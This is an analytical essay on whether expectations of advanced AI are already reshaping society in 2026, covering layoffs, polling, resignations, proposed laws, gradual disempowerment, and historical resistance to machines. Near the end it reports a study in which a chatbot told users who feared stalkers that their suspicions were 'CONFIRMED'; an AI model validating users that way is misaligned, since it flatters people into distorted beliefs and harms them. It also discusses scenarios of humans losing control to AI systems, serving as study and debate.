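Employers cited AI for 38,579 announced job cuts in May 2026, a record and about 40% of that month's total, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. In October they cited it for 1,265, which was 97% fewer than in May and the lowest figure of the year. By the end of October, market and economic conditions had overtaken AI as the most common explanation for the year's cuts. Since AI did not become less capable over those months, the reasons companies give seem to depend heavily on what they expect, or on what they think investors want to hear.

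As Lichtenberg points out, Goldman's count omits hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave, where responses to expected AI would be easiest to hide. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two American organisations that study or support the workforce, looked for jobs that companies never filled. Their results, summarised in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), show that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued on its 2005–2019 path. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

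The 1.5 million is the gap between actual employment and an extrapolated trend, so it includes the effects of everything that has changed since 2019. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring spree. AI is also unlikely to have caused the whole gap by replacing workers, because in April 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 was a month old and few companies had built anything around it. Employers could have stopped hiring then because they expected better systems or because borrowing had become expensive.

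The evidence on young workers is more specific. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026, but it hardly changed in the economy as a whole. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among new graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI. Their earnings fell by 13%, partly because they took jobs in lower-paying sectors. Interest rates are a less complete explanation for these falls, since they affect other graduates too. But the findings don't show whether AI was already doing the junior work or employers were waiting for it to do so.

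Even where employers did act on expectation, the expectation was usually too modest to pass the first test. An executive who freezes hiring because she hopes software will save a tenth of her staff's time is not preparing for superintelligence. Many of the cuts have not lasted. HCAMag cites research by the career-services firm Careerminds in which nearly a third of employers had rehired for between a quarter and half of the roles they cut, and another 35.6% for more than half. Some said their AI tools needed more human help than they expected.

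There has been no broad disruption to employment. In *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Goldman's economists observed that the year began with fears of mass layoffs, but the layoff rate stayed historically low. The four-week average of new unemployment claims was 195,000 in early November, which Goldman called the lowest on record.

Goldman expects AI to displace more workers later, perhaps abruptly. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, fell in steps during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover. A recession could therefore compress years of delayed job losses into a few months. But if employers were by then replacing people with AI that worked, those losses would be a reaction to existing AI rather than to expectations.

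Job losses can affect AI's course indirectly. Andy Challenger, of the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, said in April that whether or not individual jobs were being replaced by AI, "the money for those roles is". He meant that companies were moving money from salaries to AI. If so, people can lose their jobs because companies expect better AI, even before it exists, and the savings help to build it.

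The prospect of job losses has also produced organisations that prepare for them. Boak (2026) reported in *AI is plowing through the workplace* that RAISE US began in June 2026 with more than $500 million for education and training. One of its founders, the former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, said that unemployment could rise enough to destabilise American democracy. RAISE US is clearly a response to expected job losses, but its purpose is to help workers adapt to AI, not to redirect AI, and its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation.

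### Public opinion, protest and a resignation

Far more Americans are worried about AI than enthusiastic about it. Roser (2026) compared five recent surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* and found more negative than positive responses in all of them. In the Pew Research Center survey, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer.

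Pew had already found the same level of worry, 52%, in August 2023, up from 38% in December 2022. The sharp rise therefore came in the months after ChatGPT launched, and the level has hardly changed since, despite major advances in AI.

Other measures have changed more recently. In a poll from 18 to 21 September 2026, 53% of Democrats considered the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans (YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reported rising concern among the young. These results are compatible with Pew's flat average, because someone who was already more concerned than excited can become far more concerned without changing their answer. Macy and Evtushenko's simulations suggest that the intensity of concern matters for collective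 action.

People's reasons are mixed. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 37 countries that found pessimism about jobs and inequality. Gonzalez (2026) wrote in *Around 11 million US workers may face AI displacement* that voters around the world had soured on AI because of existential risk as well as jobs and energy use. Fear of extinction is an expectation on the scale of a technological singularity, and fear of losing a job may be too, but complaints about higher electricity bills are about data centres that already exist.

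The protests have had little effect on AI as a whole. *Why do we need social singularity?* lists hunger strikes, attempts to corrupt the data that models learn from, and strikes in the creative industries, and concedes that current protests are too small to halt AI's spread. The most successful protest was probably the 2023 strike by the Writers Guild of America, which won limits on how studios could use AI in scriptwriting but did not slow the development of the models. AI could not yet write a good film script, so the writers were largely protecting themselves against later chatbots.

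Data centres are a more promising target for anyone who wants to slow AI, since developers cannot train large models without them. By February 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a moratorium on building data centres, which Pedersen mentioned that month as a sign of political realignment. The companies' commitments kept rising through the summer and autumn, so the proposal evidently did little to deter them. A moratorium that took effect would redirect AI whatever its supporters' motives, but it would fail the expectation test if they wanted cheaper electricity or less noise.

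A clearer case of expectation came in September 2026, when Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to AI risk surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026). The newsletter also reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models to be low-risk. Anyone alarmed by his estimate was therefore reacting almost entirely to AI that did not yet exist.

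Others added to the pressure. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. On 8 October, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

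In Granovetter's model, any resignation could persuade someone else to leave. A large exodus might slow the companies down, but it might also remove the employees most likely to object to a dangerous release, which could push AI in the opposite direction from the one Coxon wanted. However, two prominent departures, an appeal and a surge of attention don't amount to an exodus or a break in society.

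### Governments

By 4 December 2026, members of the US Congress had made three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, but none had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how much further they would go.

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
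- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before they release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

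The last of these powers would be an almost pure case of redirection, because a government that limits the growth of capabilities is trying to control systems that nobody has built, and its decisions would directly affect what developers do. But most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until the middle of 2028, and developers could train several more generations of models before then.

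These proposals were before Congress within three months of Coxon's resignation, and the surge of attention may well have helped them. But Trahan's bill revises an earlier one, so at least some of the work probably began before he resigned. Proposed laws can also influence companies before they pass. OpenAI and Anthropic have both publicly discussed limits on capability, but neither has adopted one as a result of these bills.

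On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction, a scenario close to Good's intelligence explosion. According to his office's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

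Burnham's motive passes the expectation test more easily than almost anything else in 2026. But the compact does not exist yet, and international principles usually take a long time to change what companies build. It may even delay domestic law, since Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026) reports that Burnham wants such principles to come before a dedicated British AI bill.

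The European Union, which has the most developed AI law of the three, delayed part of it. An amendment to the AI Act that came into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The European Commission had given an ordinary administrative reason, that companies needed more time because the technical standards were not ready. Some politicians probably also feared that strict rules would leave Europe behind, but it is hard to say how many had superintelligence in mind.

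Pedersen counted the European delay as evidence that a social singularity was already happening, because it showed institutions failing to keep up. That follows from his definition, but the delay is weak evidence that a social singularity is changing AI's course, since postponing a rule mostly lets companies carry on as before. The same amendment banned apps that generate fake nude images of people, so the EU was able to act quickly against a harm that AI was already causing.

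The two largest school districts in the United States acted quickly for a similar reason. In September 2026, New York City announced a ban on generative AI for students in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students (*AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?*, Education Week, September 2026). Both concern tools that children already use to write essays and do homework. Teachers would have the same reason to want these restrictions even if AI never improved again, so they fail the expectation test. They change how a great many children encounter AI, but they also show that a sudden and visible restriction need not have anything to do with a technological singularity.

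### Has a break begun?

| Events | Did expecting a technological singularity cause them? | Was there a sharp break? | Did they redirect AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 trillion in commitments | Partly, alongside ordinary demand | Not yet | Yes, by speeding it up |
| Layoffs and hiring freezes | Rarely; most employers expected only productivity gains | No, though graduates in some subjects suffered | Very little |
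| Public concern | Partly | No; Pew's measure jumped in 2023, then levelled off | Not directly |
| Protests and opposition to data centres | Sometimes | No | Locally, as in film scripts |
| Coxon's resignation | Yes | No, only a surge of attention | Not so far |
| Three proposals in Congress | Largely | No | Only if they become law |
| Manchester Compact | Yes | No | Not yet |
| EU delay | Probably not | No | Slightly, by postponing constraints |
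| School bans | No | Only within schools | In classrooms, not in development |

Someone who believes that a break has begun could object that the table divides one process into nine pieces. Companies expect far better AI, so they build data centres and spend less on salaries to pay for them. Other employers expect the same AI and stop hiring graduates, voters become angry, and politicians draft laws that could slow the process down. All of this has happened in less than four years, and each step makes the next more likely, even though no single step looks like a social singularity.

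The objection is reasonable, because a real social singularity would probably also look like separate news stories at first. But the middle step, from AI spending to job cuts, is weak. If the spending were squeezing payrolls badly, layoffs blamed on AI should have risen with it. Instead they almost disappeared by October, while spending commitments grew by hundreds of billions of dollars. Companies may have stopped mentioning AI, but then the layoff figures cannot support the argument either. The last step is also incomplete, because the American proposals have not been adopted.

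The opposite view is that 2026 was a year of ordinary politics and an investment boom. Lichtenberg cites the political writer Richard Hanania, who pointed out that global growth averaged 2.9% a year from 2023 to 2025, slightly less than in the 2010s, and that interest rates look normal. People who expected to be much richer in ten years, or dead, would have little reason to save, and it would take higher interest rates to persuade them. Ordinary rates suggest that most savers expect neither, although many other things affect rates too.

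Hanania's growth figures stop in 2025, before the year AI proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics. They also measure what AI has already done to the economy, but a social singularity depends on what people believe AI will do. A country can have normal growth and low unemployment until the week of a panic. Employment in particular may be a late sign, as population size was for von Foerster's curve.

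The evidence up to early December 2026 still favors the boom-and-politics view. Most people work, study, save and vote much as they did in 2022, and the laws most likely to slow AI are still drafts. The word "ordinary" understates the investment, though, which has already given developers computing power they would not otherwise have had. The conclusion could also change quickly. If another warning like Coxon's led Congress, within a few weeks, to halt the training of more powerful models, and the halt lasted, that would very likely be a social singularity.

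## Gradual disempowerment and the question of resistance

Jedlička introduced his idea of a social singularity while arguing against forecasts in which AI changes everything and nobody stops it. He singled out two. In the first, which its proponents call gradual disempowerment, people lose influence little by little because the economy and the state no longer depend on them. In the second, smaller harms from AI pile up until society collapses. Neither requires a sudden takeover by a hostile superintelligence. If either is right, a social break might never come, or might come too late to change AI's course.

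### Losing influence one job at a time

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people reasonably well for two reasons. People deliberately steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and both depend on people to do the work. The paper suggests that this dependence may matter more, though it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

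Their example is coffee. A shopper in a rich country can buy it because farmers, shippers and baristas all want to earn a living, and because she earns one too. Nobody in the chain has to care whether she gets her coffee. AI could undo this arrangement in steps:

1. A company replaces some of its staff with AI, which it can copy cheaply and run all night, and which comes with no minimum wage or social security contributions. Its competitors have to follow or lose business.
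2. Less money goes to workers. In the United States, pay has made up about 60% of GDP for over a century and consumer spending makes up about 70%, so a large fall in pay would also change what the economy produces.
3. Companies let AI systems choose investments, suppliers and staff, because human managers are too slow to keep up.
4. Companies that have grown rich this way use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the next round of replacement easier.

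Governments also need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and over time this need pushed many governments to provide schools and extend political rights. Governments that live on oil money, which political scientists call rentier states, are under less pressure to listen to their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues expect that a government that lived on taxes from AI profits would gradually become less responsive too.

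"Gradual Disempowerment" makes a similar argument about culture. In the past, an ideology that ruined everyone who believed it tended to disappear with them. If AI systems can create ideas and pass them on without human help, that limit no longer applies.

Repairing one part of this system can weaken another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, people can still eat. But they now depend on the government for their income, and it no longer needs their taxes, which can weaken their political influence.

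Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild and a severe outcome. In the mild one, people get richer but control a shrinking share of an economy that mostly serves AI systems. In the severe one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many cannot afford necessities, and humanity might die out. Both outcomes could happen without any AI rebelling, even if each system did exactly what its owner asked.

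One mechanism in the paper is what Kulveit and colleagues call "anticipatory disinvestment", in which companies and individuals stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over and put the money into AI instead. The hiring freezes of 2025 and 2026 partly fit this description. Expecting advanced AI can therefore weaken people's position before the AI exists, whereas Jedlička mainly considers expectations that lead people to resist.

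### Harms that add up to a collapse

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes "decisive" risks from "accumulative" ones. In a decisive catastrophe, one overwhelming event, such as the creation of a hostile superintelligence, ruins humanity. An accumulative catastrophe starts with many AI systems causing separate, local problems. These spread through the connections between markets, governments and armies, and make each other worse. Society gradually loses its ability to recover, until a shock it could once have survived brings it down.

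Her illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Faked videos have made public debate almost impossible, criminals hack household appliances to steal identities, and governments watch everyone. People have lived with each of these problems for years. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and people who no longer trust any source of information cannot agree on a response. Regional conflicts grow into wars, and civilisation may never recover.

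Kulveit's world could look prosperous and orderly throughout, while Kasirzadeh's decays for years and then collapses. Her collapse is abrupt and radical, but it is not a social singularity, because people are reacting to blackouts rather than to a technology they expect.

The weakest step in Kasirzadeh's account is the last, the claim that the damage would be permanent. She considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects for good. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. This is a good reason to think a crisis would spread, but a much weaker reason to think its damage would be permanent, since most economies recovered from the pandemic within a few years.

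### Jedlička's objection

The criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?* can be set out as three premises and a conclusion:

1. The two accounts contain feedback that makes the danger worse, but none that holds it back.
2. When new technology disrupted people's lives in the past, they organised against it.
3. People would do the same with AI, and their resistance could change its course.
4. A smooth slide into disempowerment or collapse is therefore unlikely.

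Jedlička considers both accounts technologically deterministic because they assume that technology develops by its own logic and society merely adapts. He prefers the historian Alex Roland's metaphor, in which a technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. Kulveit and colleagues argue, however, that the companies and countries that adopt a technology will outcompete those that refuse it. The outcome is therefore the same even though everyone is free to refuse.

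The conclusion is also weaker than it first appears. Jedlička writes that a smooth transition is unlikely, "at least not without attempts at significant revolt". But an attempt can fail, and people who revolted and lost would be just as disempowered as people who never tried. To rule out disempowerment itself, and not only a smooth transition to it, he would need to show that resistance would succeed.

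His claim about feedback is only partly true of Kasirzadeh. Her diagram of accumulating risk zigzags, and she explains in a note that the dips represent local recoveries. In another note she discusses the point at which "negative feedback can no longer contain an escalating process", so she assumes that some feedback contains it until then. She also proposes a network of oversight bodies to watch for accumulating harms. But none of these checks has any effect in her 2040 story, and public resistance only makes matters worse. Citizens object to surveillance, so governments increase it, and the riots after the blackout add to the chaos.

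Jedlička should take that possibility more seriously. Resistance holds back a danger only if it reduces whatever provoked the resistance. A riot that wins food aid reduces hunger, but one that leads to a crackdown increases resentment and leads to a larger riot. His paper's account of runaway polarisation supports this point, but he mostly treats conflict as something that would interrupt the slide.

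Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, boycotts, protests and revolution, and explain why they expect each to lose its force. They argue that people would "not necessarily" notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it, because pressure in one part of society spreads to the others. A section of their paper covers countermeasures, including compulsory human oversight of important decisions, taxes on AI revenue, limits on what AI systems may own, and faster democratic procedures. They think limits on AI would mostly delay disempowerment, because the more money a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get round it.

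Jedlička concedes some of this. He says "Gradual Disempowerment" touches on conflict but assumes that AI-enhanced security forces would hold off a revolution. That is fair, since the paper argues against revolution in only a few paragraphs. He is less fair when he cites its comparison of people to "cattle in an industrial farm" as a sign that it predicts AI systems will neutralise or placate everyone. The comparison describes people who can neither understand nor influence the economy that feeds them, and the paper applies it to the severe outcome, not to its general forecast.

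The real disagreement is therefore about whether resistance would succeed, and history offers some evidence on that.

### What the machine-breakers achieved

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812. In Nottinghamshire, where the movement began, they mainly attacked stocking frames, a type of knitting machine already over two centuries old, rather than the power looms that Jedlička describes them as protesting against. They were angry with employers who used the frames to make shoddy goods and cut pay. Some employers gave way on pay for a time, but textile machinery continued to spread. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death, the government sent in thousands of soldiers, and the authorities at York hanged more than a dozen men in January 1813.

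The Swing Riots were much larger. From 1830 to 1832, farm labourers across England burned barns, sent landowners threatening letters signed "Captain Swing", and destroyed threshing machines, which separate grain from its husks. Threshing by hand had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income. A horse-powered machine let each worker thresh about five times as much as by hand, and a water-powered one about ten times as much.

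Historians have disagreed about how much threshing machines contributed to the riots of 1830, because that year also brought a bad harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium. *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) compared 9,674 parishes. It identified machines from 549 relevant advertisements, found by searching 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to July 1830 for "threshing machine", and from official farming surveys. The probability of a riot was 26.1% in parishes with at least one recorded machine and 13.6% in parishes with none.

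This comparison can understate the effect, because farmers may have avoided buying machines where labourers seemed likely to riot, and many machines were never advertised. Caprettini and Voth therefore used differences in soil, which farmers could hardly change. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and parishes on heavy clay had fewer machines. Other things being equal, a parish entirely on heavy soil had 0.034 fewer recorded machines and 0.218 fewer riots than a parish with no heavy soil. Dividing 0.218 by 0.034 gives about 6.4 extra riots for each recorded machine, compared with 0.39 when they used the machine counts directly.

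The two estimates are very far apart, probably in part because each recorded machine stands for several that nobody advertised. But the calculation also assumes that soil affected riots only through the machines. If wheat-growing parishes had more labourers who were poor and idle in winter, 6.4 is too high, although the study adjusts for the share of people working in agriculture. It is much more certain that the machines caused riots than how many they caused.

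The labourers attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone. The army put the riots down and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, most of which the authorities did not carry out. However, the rioters may have had some success in slowing mechanisation. *Rage against the machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2018), a policy brief on an earlier version of the research, reported that farmers in riot areas afterwards avoided installing new machines of any kind, and that people living closer to the riots took out fewer patents. The abstract of a working paper, also called *Rage Against the Machines*, puts the slowdown at "decades". This finding deserves less confidence than the link between machines and riots, because the abstract of the 2020 article leaves it out. Any delay was also local, and steam-powered threshing was common across England by the later nineteenth century.

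The riots may have had more effect on politics. According to research cited by Caprettini and Voth, they helped bring about a period of institutional reform that included the Reform Act of 1832. The Act gave more men the vote, though few of them were farm labourers.

Jedlička is right that disruptive technology has provoked organised resistance, but his own examples give little support to the idea that resistance changes the technology's course. He concedes that the direct impact of this resistance was often short-lived. Resistance was also far from automatic, since about three-quarters of the parishes with a recorded threshing machine had no riot.

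Parishes near manufacturing towns, where labourers could find other work, had fewer riots. The 2018 brief also found suggestive evidence that machines provoked less unrest where parishes gave the poor more generous relief. AI that could do nearly every job would leave workers without other work to turn to, which suggests more unrest than in 1830. But in the mild version of gradual disempowerment, incomes rise and every citizen perhaps receives a payment. The labourers rioted when they lost their winter wages, so their example is weak evidence of how people would react to losing influence while getting richer.

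### When opposition did redirect a technology

Opponents of nuclear power in West Germany did much better. In 1975, farmers, winegrowers and students occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, and the reactor never went into operation. The movement helped create the Green Party, which entered the national government in 1998 and negotiated a gradual end to nuclear power. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, then reversed itself within days of the Fukushima accident in March 2011. It took the oldest reactors offline at once, and the last three closed in April 2023.

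European opponents of genetically modified (GM) crops also succeeded. In the late 1990s, shoppers turned against GM food, supermarkets removed it from their own products, and the EU stopped approving new GM crops for several years. The United States, Canada and Argentina won a trade case over the delays in 2006, but the ruling did little to bring the crops to European fields. Since 2015, EU law has let member states ban the cultivation of approved GM crops, and many have. European farmers have grown very little GM produce apart from one type of insect-resistant maize, mainly in Spain.

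These cases are closer to a social singularity than the machine-breaking was, because the opponents acted largely on harms they expected. In March 2011, people changed their beliefs about what could happen to Germany's reactors, although the reactors themselves had not changed. The decision was sudden, but it followed 36 years of campaigning, which had given Germany an anti-nuclear party, a phase-out plan and a large sympathetic public. Jedlička's suggestion that pressure might build for decades and then erupt is plausible given this example, although the eruption here was an orderly change of policy.

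The successes had limits that matter for AI. Opponents changed what happened on their own territory but did not stop the technology elsewhere. France kept its reactors, American farmers planted GM crops on a vast scale, and Europe still imports GM soya to feed its animals. Refusing was also practical because Germany had other sources of electricity and Europe had conventional seeds. Going without GM maize did not make Europe fall behind, but Kulveit and colleagues fear that countries which gave up AI's benefits would, leaving the most powerful economies in countries whose people had the least influence.

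The winners also had more to withhold than the losers. German protesters had votes that a party could win, and European shoppers had money that supermarkets wanted. The Swing rioters could not vote, and farmers with threshing machines needed less of their labor in winter. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but they fit the main reply to Jedlička fairly well.

### Resistance once people have nothing to withhold

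Strikes work because employers need workers, and revolts often succeed because soldiers refuse to shoot. If AI replaces both workers and soldiers, people could be angrier than ever and still have no way to make anyone listen. Kulveit and colleagues make this argument separately for workers, taxpayers and soldiers.

A simple model shows why timing matters. Suppose people do a share h of all necessary work and AI does the rest. If a share m of workers join a general strike, and the strikers are spread evenly, the strike stops a share m × h of output. Suppose also that h starts at 90% and falls by 4 percentage points a year, while m starts at 5% and rises by 4 points a year as anger grows.

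| Year | Work done by people (h) | Workers who strike (m) | Output lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 5% | 4.5% |
| 5 | 70% | 25% | 17.5% |
| 10 | 50% | 45% | 22.5% |
| 15 | 30% | 65% | 19.5% |
| 20 | 10% | 85% | 8.5% |

If the government gives in once a strike cuts output by 20%, a strike can succeed only between about year 7 and year 14. By year 20 nearly everyone is willing to strike, but a strike would have little effect on output. If support grows slightly more slowly, by 3 percentage points a year instead of 4, the loss never exceeds 17.5% and no strike succeeds.

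Real strikers are unevenly spread across jobs, which could help them. A few thousand people who maintain power stations or chip factories could stop far more than their share of output, as long as machines cannot do those jobs. Workers might even become more powerful for a while. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified projection in which wages rise early in automation, as people concentrate on the tasks that machines cannot yet do, and then collapse before automation is complete. But workers would then have the most bargaining power while their wages were rising and they had the least reason to complain.

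Votes are less tied to work. Pensioners have great political influence in many democracies, although most of them have no job and so cannot strike. Norway grew rich on oil and remained democratic, probably because its democracy was already well established when the oil arrived. Both examples suggest that institutions can outlast the need that helped to create them. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that elections might continue while AI systems drafted the laws, advised the ministers and carried out the decisions, so voting would change less and less. They could add that Norway still relies on human officials and soldiers to uphold its election results.

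Revolution is the last resort, and two things currently limit how a government can respond to one. Treating the population too badly would alienate the families of its own police and soldiers, and individual officers can refuse orders. Autonomous weapons and automated surveillance would weaken both limits. Kulveit and colleagues think a state with advanced AI might be able to detect unrest and shut it down before it had any effect.

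This fear is reasonable, but it is a prediction about states that do not exist yet. It assumes that the government keeps control of its AI systems, that machines can replace soldiers as well as analysts, and that protesters get little help from AI of their own. Any of these assumptions could be false. Jedlička would presumably reply that people would revolt before the machines were ready, which again makes the outcome depend on timing.

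People can also lose the ability to challenge decisions while they still have the right to. Sahoo (2026) argues in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* that institutions which hand decisions to AI will let their own experts go, leaving nobody who knows how to challenge a decision when the need arises. In his simulation, this loss becomes irreversible after 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 if governments adopt standard safeguards. Those figures come from the assumptions in his model and not from observed institutions, so they can't be used to predict dates. The mechanism is familiar, though, since an office that has not done its own accounts for ten years cannot easily check its accountant's work.

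### Which would come first

People have not yet lost their leverage. American film studios needed their writers in 2023 and had to bargain with them over AI. Many employers who cut jobs because of AI have since hired people back, which they would not have done if AI could do all the work. In the model's terms, most countries are still near year 0, with high h and low m.

This strengthens Jedlička's case in a way he does not spell out. People who resist because of what they expect AI to do can strike, vote and legislate while everyone still depends on them. If they wait until AI has taken their jobs, they will have less to withhold. If lost leverage is the main danger, resistance based on expectation is the most likely to come in time. But expectation can also lead students to abandon a profession and employers to stop training for it, which shortens the time available.

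It is less clear whether people will want to resist. The best direct evidence on how they behave towards AI comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which used an AI classifier to examine 1.5 million conversations with the Claude chatbot from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the other two had co-written Kulveit's paper. The study looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace their moral judgments, or take over decisions that ought to reflect their own values.

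Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At a hundred million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 daily. In some of these conversations, the chatbot told users who thought conspirators were stalking them that their suspicions were "CONFIRMED". Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

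Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, because a single conversation rarely shows what the user did next. In 0.048% of conversations, they found signs that the user had actually adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018%, they found signs that the user had acted against their own values. These are probably underestimates, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never tell the chatbot.

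In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is uncertain. Newer models may have behaved differently, users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

The study acknowledges that none of this measures gradual disempowerment as Kulveit and colleagues define it. Someone who lets a chatbot write all her messages to her boyfriend, for example, still has her vote and her job. The ratings are more relevant to resistance. Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with a moderate or severe risk more often than to conversations in general. They had mostly asked for the guidance and liked getting it, whereas Jedlička expects some people to rebel when AI limits their freedom. However, users gave well below average ratings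 to conversations in which they showed signs of having acted against their own values, often by sending a message the chatbot had drafted. Some wrote that "it wasn't me". People do seem to object when they notice what they have given up, but most users whose beliefs were distorted never noticed.

Several measurements could show whether resistance or lost leverage is ahead. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of GDP that AI produces, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, the role of AI in security forces, and how far democratic decisions still affect outcomes. It would also be useful to track the sources of tax revenue, because a government that raised most of its money from a handful of AI companies would have less reason to fear its voters, even if it had not yet ignored them. Fewer protests would be ambiguous, because people might be content or might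 have given up.

Strikes would provide a sharper test. Caprettini and Voth compared parishes with and without threshing machines. Researchers could similarly compare industries where AI can replace strikers with industries where it cannot, over several years. If strikes over equally serious grievances began to fail in the first group but still succeeded in the second, workers would be losing their leverage, regardless of how angry they reported being in opinion polls.

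## The case for centring social change

Strikes, hiring and tax revenue are facts about a society, not about an AI system. Most AI forecasts start with the system. They estimate when it will reach AGI or superintelligence, then work out what happens to everyone else. Some writers think forecasters and governments should start with society instead. None of them makes the whole case, but together their reasons form an argument with four premises:

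1. AI's future matters because of what happens to people and institutions.
2. What happens to them depends on diffusion (the spread of a technology into actual use), law and interpretation as well as on capability.
3. Social effects can come before a capability threshold, long after it or without it.
4. Thresholds such as AGI are too ill-defined to organise plans around.

### Why AI's future matters

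Almost everybody accepts that AI matters because of its effects on people. Even those who most fear superintelligence fear it because it might kill everyone. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, observed in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that people care about AGI because of its presumed impacts, even though a definition of AGI has to describe the system itself.

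The premise may be too narrow. If some AI systems can suffer, a world in which people flourish and those systems are miserable is not a good outcome. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis also seems worth having even before any institution finds a use for it. But these examples only add to the list of things that matter without removing people from it.

A bigger limitation is that the premise favours neither side, since someone who studies only capability can accept it and reply that capability decides what happens to people. The rest of the argument has to show that this reply is wrong, or at least incomplete.

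### From a working model to a changed society

Narayanan and Kapoor made the fullest case against that reply in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so by "normal" they do not mean minor. They reject the view of AI as something like a separate species that will determine its own future.

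They divide the path from laboratory to society into stages. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model, and innovation turns it into products. Adoption happens when one person or firm decides to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of that use, often with changes to laws, habits and the structure of firms. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden advance in invention need not speed up the later stages.

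"The Social Singularity and the Technological Singularity" uses electricity as its main historical example. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity's benefits barely appeared in productivity statistics. Factory owners who installed electric power gained little until they redesigned whole factories around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained people.

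A medical example shows why tests can mislead. The software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis, so the tool had partly been detecting what doctors already knew.

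Law can limit what an AI system does, however capable the system is. It cannot do the whole job of a medical researcher if society refuses to let it run large experiments on people. Interpretation matters too. Jedlička gives the example of the printing press, which made it possible to spread Reformation ideas to a mass public. What people did with those ideas depended on their politics and on how they understood their situation.

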